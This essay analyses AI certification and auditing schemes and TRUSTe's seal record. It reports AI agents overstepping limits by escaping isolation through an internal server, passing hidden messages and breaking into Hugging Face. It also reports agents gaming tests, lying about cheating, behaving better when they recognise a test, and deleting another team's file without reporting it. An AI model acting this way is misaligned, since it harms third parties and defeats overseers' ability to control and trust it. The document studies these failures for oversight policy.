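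The issue date of OpenAI's certificate is the hardest to establish. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* states the certificate's scope but gives no date. The date in the table comes from StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a third-party tracker that recorded the standard on OpenAI's trust portal. OpenAI's own pages are inconsistent, as its *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on 28 July, covers two other ISO standards but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

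None of these scopes guarantees how a model behaves. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The *Spring 2026 Cloud QMS master certificate* (2026), which EY CertifyPoint issued to Google's cloud business for quality management under a different standard, states that an assessment based on samples does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

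### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models were mostly supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They communicated by leaving files on the server for one another, and they reached the internet by making it send requests for them.

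In July OpenAI gave agents a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, pooled what they found on a rebuilt message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

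On a plain reading, the main failure was outside the scope of the certificate, which covers OpenAI's "consumer and business AI products and models". The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only and ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI also reports that the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked.

Two details make this less certain. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the exploits and copied private test data into a public dataset. If OpenAI sells that model, the certificate may cover how the company manages it, though perhaps not how it behaves in an internal test. The certificate's scope also refers to OpenAI's role as an "AI producer", which could include some model training and evaluation. Only the full certificate and the auditor's report could settle this.

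Part of the failure was in management, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to monitor their AI and respond to problems. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the message board and decided the evaluation could continue. If the certificate covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, the certifier should ask why these warnings did not reach the right people. If it doesn't, a company can be certified for managing AI without the certifier examining some of its riskiest work.

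The outside investigation was not designed to answer this question. Two staff members from the AI evaluation group METR and one from the safety research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They studied the agents' behavior and reasoning, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week, so the missed warnings of May and June fell largely outside their task. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind 95% of the activity. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information.

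The AI Incident Database links the case to a later one that may be closer to the certificate's scope. In September 2026, OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to external hosts in 53 instances. ChatGPT is a consumer product, but it is unclear from the headline whether the agents were part of ChatGPT or only had access to its users' images.

The database entry also quotes a news article about unwanted hacks that were apparently discovered when the UK's AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic model involved was Mythos 5. Anthropic's certificate was a year and a half old by then, and its public description does not make clear whether it covers Mythos 5 in a test run by someone else.

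### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a search had found no failures at all. With so few certified systems, this would be weak evidence that certificates work. If each system independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* systems fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

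*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The middle column of the table assumes that every failure becomes public. The last column assumes that only one in four does.

| Systems with no reported failure | Highest compatible failure rate | If one failure in four becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 56% |
| 100 | 3% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 4% |

With only 10 systems and patchy reporting, the absence of known failures doesn't rule out any failure rate. Even if all 10 had failed, there would be a 5.6% chance that none of the failures had become public. The first row matches the number of named holders in Germany, South Korea and France, but a single failure rate for their eight certificates would mean little because they cover chatbots, a language model, a provincial government and several companies' working methods.

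The one-in-four figure is invented, but there are good reasons to expect failures to be under-reported. None of the voluntary schemes is known to require certificate holders to publish their failures, and the reports that would reveal weaknesses are usually confidential. OpenAI, for example, gives its SOC 2 report (an auditor's report on security controls) only to logged-in users, according to its *Trust Portal*.

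The OpenAI case also shows that a count of failures can miss one that has not yet been disclosed. On 10 June 2026, StackPosture recorded no security incidents for OpenAI in the public sources it tracks. By then, agents had been leaving each other messages for four weeks, and they had first reached the internet on 26 May. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

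Changes to a system blur the record further. If an auditor examined version 3 of a loan model and the lender now runs version 9, a failure today may have nothing to do with what the auditor saw. The same goes for a success. Dates can also exclude a failure by a few days. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers the year to 30 June 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in the second week of July. (The report also concerns OpenAI's products, while the agents were on its research infrastructure.)

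### TRUSTe, a seal with a measured record

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on sign-up and payment pages. Like the AI certificates, the seals were voluntary, and their holders included Microsoft and eBay. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were safer.

To measure trustworthiness independently of TRUSTe and the sites themselves, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited and tested websites. The software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It installed the programs a site offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman then checked about half a million popular sites against the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine.

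| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

If TRUSTe's members had been as safe as other sites, about 23 would have failed the tests, but 50 did. A visitor who saw the seal therefore had reason to trust the site slightly less. Edelman uses probability theory to show that a seal should increase trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Here, 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

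Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the sites most eager for a seal were those with something to hide. The same problem arises when a bad AI developer applies for certification because the test is easy to pass. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own reports and earned a fee from each site it certified. Sites that failed later faced few consequences. By the time of the study, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change at any member site.

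Customers should eventually have stopped trusting the seal if it was uninformative, but Edelman suggests that they learned slowly. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, which gave the seal a good reputation that less trustworthy sites could then exploit. Membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy. By January 2006, 3.4% of the 1,554 members were untrustworthy, counting less-visited sites that the table above leaves out. The trend is less certain than the main result because Edelman had no old test results and judged past members by how their sites behaved later.

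TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every site it certified had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings. If enough bad sites apply, a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still have members that are worse than average, and a bad site can improve and still be worse than most.

A better objection is that the study measured what users expected from the seal more than what TRUSTe had promised. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could send customers hundreds of emails a week and fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That seems right, and people probably read AI certificates the same way.

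Edelman also checked whether TRUSTe's members did worse only because they ran more complicated sites, which can fail in more ways. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. But the data don't establish whether operators of bad sites sought the seal or whether some operators became careless once they had it.

BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, an American business association. Its members did better than average, which suggests that stricter checks help, but three failures are too few to be sure. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate for complicated sites was in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new applicants for its privacy seal.

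### The missed recertifications

TRUSTe also told website visitors that it rechecked every certified company each year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how and when it certified companies. The FTC approved the final order in March 2015 (FTC, 2015).

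The case shows that a seal can stay on display long after the checks behind it have stopped, and that customers have no way to notice. It took a regulator to expose the lapse. This is a reason to ask when a certified AI system was last audited. The case doesn't explain Edelman's result, because the membership data in that study end in January 2006, just as the period in the complaint begins. The FTC also didn't allege that the unchecked sites had harmed anyone.

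### How far the comparison with AI goes

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines applicants more closely than TRUSTe did, so a bad company should find it harder to pass. The known certificate holders among AI developers are large companies with reputations to lose, but TRUSTe's first members were reputable too. If Edelman's account applies to AI, problems would appear among later, less well-known holders.

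Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI systems than for websites. SiteAdvisor could test half a million websites with the same software because spam and spyware look much the same everywhere. An invented payment in a bank's report, unfair interview scores and a break-in by AI agents have little in common, and many AI systems run inside companies where no outsider can test them. TRUSTe's record can't be used to estimate how often certified AI systems fail, but it shows that a voluntary seal can attract worse applicants than average and still survive for years. An AI certification scheme therefore has to show that its own applicants aren't worse than average.

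### What a scheme would have to publish

To measure whether a certificate predicts anything, researchers would need to know who applied, what the assessor found and what happened afterwards. At a minimum, a scheme would have to publish:

- every application, including refusals and withdrawals, with the assessor's measurements where there are any
- the exact scope and version, the dates of each audit, and any suspension or withdrawal
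- later incidents, using one definition of an incident for all holders, and when the holder first knew of each
- how much people used the system, for example the number of decisions it made
- the same information on incidents and use for similar systems without a certificate

Error counts can mislead when they ignore how much each system is used. If a certified loan model makes 20 serious errors in a million decisions and an uncertified one makes 2 in 10,000, the certified model has ten times as many errors on record but one-tenth the error rate.

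Refusals are just as useful, because they help separate the effect of a certificate from the quality of the companies that apply. If a scheme has a numerical threshold, researchers can compare applicants that barely passed with those that barely failed. These groups should be similar in most other ways, so the certificate would be a more likely explanation for any difference in how often their systems later failed.

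Current registers contain very little information about whether certified systems failed later. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the holder, the standard and a date, 21 October 2025, but no scope, audit findings or incidents. Schellman's *ISO business policy* refers customers to a directory where they can check whether a certificate is still valid. Such a directory would have helped with TRUSTe's lapsed checks, but a certificate's validity doesn't show how the certified system has performed.

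Publishing complaints would be an easy first step. Edelman proposed this for privacy seals, modeled on the US Department of Transportation's tables of airline complaints. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, similarly calls for common measurements and incident reporting protocols for AI.

Even with full disclosure, it would take a long time to tell whether a small scheme's certification reduced failures. Suppose 10% of uncertified systems fail within a year and certification halves that to 5%. Researchers would need about 435 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is far more than the number of known holders of any national certificate for AI systems.

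## What carries over to certifying frontier models

Showing whether certification reduces failures would require hundreds of comparable systems, and too few companies build frontier models to provide them. Assessors would have to rely on tests and inspections of each model. Some of these tests now give comparable results, which most national schemes did not achieve. Deciding what result should count as a pass is harder, as is knowing whether the result still applies a month later.

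### What the schemes measured and what is testable now

| Property | Closest check in a national scheme | Test available now | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon | None | Sets of difficult tasks, though models can cheat on them | Developers set their own |
| Resistance to misuse | Outside attacks on applications in Singapore; providers' own attack trials in Germany | Large trials of attempts to get round a model's safeguards | Depends on how persistent an attacker one assumes |
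| Deception | None | Comparing a model's account with a log of its actions | Hard to set, since some lies leave no trace |
| Conduct as an agent | Singapore's starter kit for agents | Repeated tasks that tempt an agent to cheat | Depends on the harm a lapse could do |
| Security of the weights | Access controls and encryption under Germany's C5 | Security audits and attempted break-ins | Depends on which attackers one wants to keep out |

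The national schemes mostly checked whether a product did its job properly. An assessor of dangerous capabilities has to find out what harm a model could help someone cause, so a more capable model may well be more worrying. Developers have usually set the thresholds for extreme risks themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that developers identify and establish these thresholds. A developer could therefore choose a threshold its model will not exceed, much as a German chatbot provider can choose its own error limit.

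Capability scores are also less reliable than they look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on a set of hacking tasks and found that more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Scores that count these passes overstate a model's skill at the tasks, although its ability to get round the rules is also a concern.

Deception is partly measurable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Testers can catch this kind of lie because they have a record of what the model did, but they have no such record of why it did it.

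Checking weight security is closest to what auditors already do. The weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can strip out the model's safeguards. An auditor can check who has access to the files and hire people to try to steal them. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for weights, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, so a certification scheme could at least state which level it requires. But a conventional security audit would also need to treat the model as a possible intruder, since OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in 2026.

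### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a loan model, which can't tell an auditor's records from a bank's, a frontier model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when they treated the situation as a test.

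Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of real tasks. It recognises a share *r* of test tasks and behaves perfectly in those. The tester will then measure a rate of

*p* × (1 − *r*).

If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.5%. It would pass a threshold of 1% although its real rate is five times the threshold. Running more tests would not help, because the tester would only get a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate.

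The remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary work or to study ordinary work directly. Assessors need access to do either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. It recommends instead giving them employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, with continuous assessment and a detailed public report at least quarterly.

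### Changing versions and unlimited uses

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Malta's certificate was to last two years, and LNE's lasts three. Malta's requirement that an auditor confirm each material change suits software that changes twice a year, but frontier models may change too often for it.

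The software around a model also affects how it behaves. When Kouremetis gave models stricter instructions not to cheat, the overall rate of cheating fell by about three-quarters, but a few models cheated more. A useful certificate would therefore have to name the version, instructions, tools and filters that the assessor examined.

General-purpose use makes the scope even harder to define. An assessor of interview software can study job interviews, but people use the same frontier model for tax advice, chemistry homework and running a company's servers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reports that California's Chamber of Commerce objected to an early version of the state's audit bill for this reason. The Chamber argued that no seven-member commission could have the expertise to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and everything else.

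One answer is to define the scope by danger instead of use. The same committee analysis quotes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. This gives the assessor a manageable job but leaves out most of what can go wrong in a hospital, so hospitals would still need tests of the whole application, as in Singapore.

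### What the Gray Swan tracker adds

The tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the questions private so they don't end up in training data, and publishes the results for each model.

In the cheating test, agents do ordinary jobs in which a shortcut is available. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with each variant run five times. One agent, asked to free up storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

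Knowing about a gap of that size helps a company choose an agent, and no national scheme has published anything comparable. Gray Swan also doesn't wait for developers to apply, so a bad developer can't seek out an easy test, as TRUSTe's members could, or quietly avoid a hard one.

The cheating rate still needs careful reading because it is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and a buyer whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know. The rate also treats deleting a colleague's file the same as a harmless shortcut. And if a company gave an agent 10,000 jobs a day like those in the test, an agent with a 0.8% rate would cheat on 80 of them.

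The tracker's misuse figures show why thresholds are difficult. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards succeeds. The last column below is a calculation that assumes 100 independent attempts.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chemical safeguards broken, one attempt | At least one break in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 76% |
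| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 99.7% |

Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who fails with one trick may fail with similar ones. But the calculation shows that a fourfold difference per attempt can become very small when an attacker keeps trying. A threshold of, say, 2% per attempt would separate Astra from the other two without establishing that any of them is safe. It would need an assumption about how many attempts an attacker can make before the developer notices and closes the account.

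The harm a break could do depends on what the model knows and whether the attacker could use the answer. The break rates also don't show whether a developer protects its weights or controls its unreleased models. An agent that recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, or hid its cheating well enough, would score better than it should.

### AVERI's assurance levels

Auditors with access inside a company can check things that a public test cannot. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

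Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access and resembles what the large developers already arrange, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", meaning that one country could rely on it to check another's compliance with an agreement. At the levels in between, the auditor sees more non-public information and takes less on trust.

An auditor who tested only released products could not have found the message board that OpenAI's agents built on an internal server in 2026. One with continuous access to internal logs could have found it in May, before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

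The levels rate the audit rather than the model, so a Level 3 audit could conclude, very reliably, that a developer's safeguards are poor. Buyers could misread the levels as easily as they could the similar difference between Type 1 and Type 2 audits. A developer that advertised a "Level 3 audit" would sound better than a rival with Level 1, whatever the auditors found.

AVERI's scale is a proposal and nobody issues certificates under it. By its launch the institute had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, including donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage sees those donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may be right, but the institute promotes independent audits while depending partly on people whose wealth may be tied to the companies being audited.

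### Starting with voluntary certificates

Supporters of voluntary certification can argue that assessors need practice before their verdicts become binding. Anthropic took roughly this position in 2024. It expected outside testing to become a legal requirement but thought people would learn what the standards should be only by building a prototype. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outside assessors can help confirm a developer's safety claims and bring expertise the developer lacks. Singapore's pilot, which led to a usable guide, supports this.

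Frontier developers have also been more willing to take part than Malta's software companies were. Six large AI companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A slightly different group of six signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, and each must hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

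The weak point of voluntary schemes for frontier models is probably that the developer chooses the examiner, and often the scope and what the public can read, rather than low uptake. Anthropic has gone further than most on access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. Because such access is voluntary, the company can also withdraw it.

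California has tried to improve the examiners while keeping audits voluntary. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish its criteria and set up procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

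The liability incentive became much weaker in the final law. In an early version, summarised by CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified when someone got hurt, though the injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. The law firm Pillsbury told developers in 2025 that certification might become a "strategic asset" in court. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

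Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" helps explain why the weaker version is better. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $10 million a year in damages and a careless one $50 million, and certification would halve both amounts. The certificate is then worth $5 million a year to the careful developer and $25 million to the careless one. Careless developers might leave more evidence for their victims to use, which would narrow the gap. But unless assessors were good at rejecting careless developers, those developers would have the strongest incentive to apply.

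The remaining reward is modest, so SB 813 could face the same low demand as Malta's scheme and Germany's AIC4. The law also requires each designated organisation to report its methods and any funding changes every year, but not what its audits found or whom it turned down. It does apply a lesson from German and Singaporean marketing by requiring the agency to state prominently that it does not endorse any AI system.

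### Making audits compulsory

Compulsory audits remove the adverse selection that comes from letting developers choose whether to apply. They also produce information about developers who would rather not provide any. Amodei now argues for compulsory audits, comparing frontier models to aircraft, which regulators don't allow to fly until they pass technical tests.

WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed such a law on 6 July. According to the Californian committee's analysis, the law covers developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets all materials reasonably needed, assesses internal controls, and reports significant departures from the law's requirements.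 The attorney general can see the report, and the public gets a summary.

This is better access than most national schemes provided, but the auditor still checks the developer against its own promises, as in Malta. Unlike Malta's, the Illinois framework is public, so outsiders can at least criticise it if it is weak.

Even when audits are compulsory, the developer still hires and pays the auditor. California's rules, too, allow an assessed company to pay the market rate as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. More than 100 researchers and practitioners called for a similar ban on result-dependent fees in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They also wanted evaluators to have full control over what they publish and no other significant business with the company.

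Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's detailed rules still have large gaps. They don't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and they can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access next time if its report is harsh. This worry applies even to evaluators that take no fee.

According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations. It had carried out no paid evaluations. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

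All this shows how hard it is to find money and access that don't come from the industry, though it doesn't show that the evaluators were lenient. Anthropic's policy framework suggests government or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on the developer it examines. No national scheme tried that for its auditors, and it seems the most promising change to the usual arrangement.

The supply of qualified auditors is another constraint. California business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" when they opposed an earlier bill. They had an interest in delay, but Singapore also found that companies had no clear definition of a qualified tester. If a law requires annual audits before there are enough competent auditors, incompetent auditors will carry out some of them.

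### Government testing and approval

Government evaluators don't need a developer's repeat business, and a government can forbid a release. The government may also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that it can't share with a private auditor. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can carry out demanding evaluations. It caught five models cheating. It also found agents from Anthropic and OpenAI taking unauthorised actions online, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

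*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release and before internal use. The tests before internal use would have covered the research models behind OpenAI's incident. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations, so they would face the same problems of pay and supply.

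| Design | Who examines | Legal effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | None | Six signatories; auditors due by 31 December |
| AVERI's levels | Outside auditors | None | Proposal |
| California's SB 813 | Organisations designated by the state | Courts may consider an audit | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois law | Auditors hired by the developers | Annual audit compulsory | Signed in July 2026 |
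| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a model | Revised bill, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Bill, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Government could block a model | Discussion draft |

The national schemes give some reasons for caution. Malta's regulator could not match private pay for specialists, and the gap is presumably much wider for people who can evaluate frontier models. A government that both sets and applies the standard may also find it hard to notice its own mistakes, as South Korea's TTA did. Speed is also a problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, and an approval process that took even a month per model would have had five models to handle from nine days in November.

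### The case against certifying now

Sceptics accept that outsiders should test frontier models, but they object to turning uncertain results into a certificate. A test result comes with a date, a method and a margin of error. A certificate omits these and reports only a pass, which customers, judges and purchasing officers then rely on. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of these evaluations and the independence of the people who run them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether evaluations on the terms Anthropic has chosen will amount to meaningful oversight.

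The national schemes give this view a good deal of support. X0PA's and Telekom's exaggerated claims about their assessments were fairly harmless, because they concerned recruitment software and chatbots. If a government approved a frontier model and the model then helped someone attack a power grid, the approval might have led the grid's operators to drop other precautions.

If certification waits for better science, the public will have little besides the developers' own accounts of their models in the meantime. The case for waiting is strongest for a general mark that declares a model safe, and much weaker for narrow published findings that state which version was tested, what access the testers had and who paid them.

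A model that recognises a test will usually behave better than it otherwise would, so a clean result may overstate its safety. A bad result is harder to dismiss. If testers watch a model delete another team's files or give out instructions for a weapon, it can do those things, whatever it does elsewhere. Current tests are therefore a sounder basis for stopping a release than for approving one, and a government could use them now to block models that fail without certifying those that pass.
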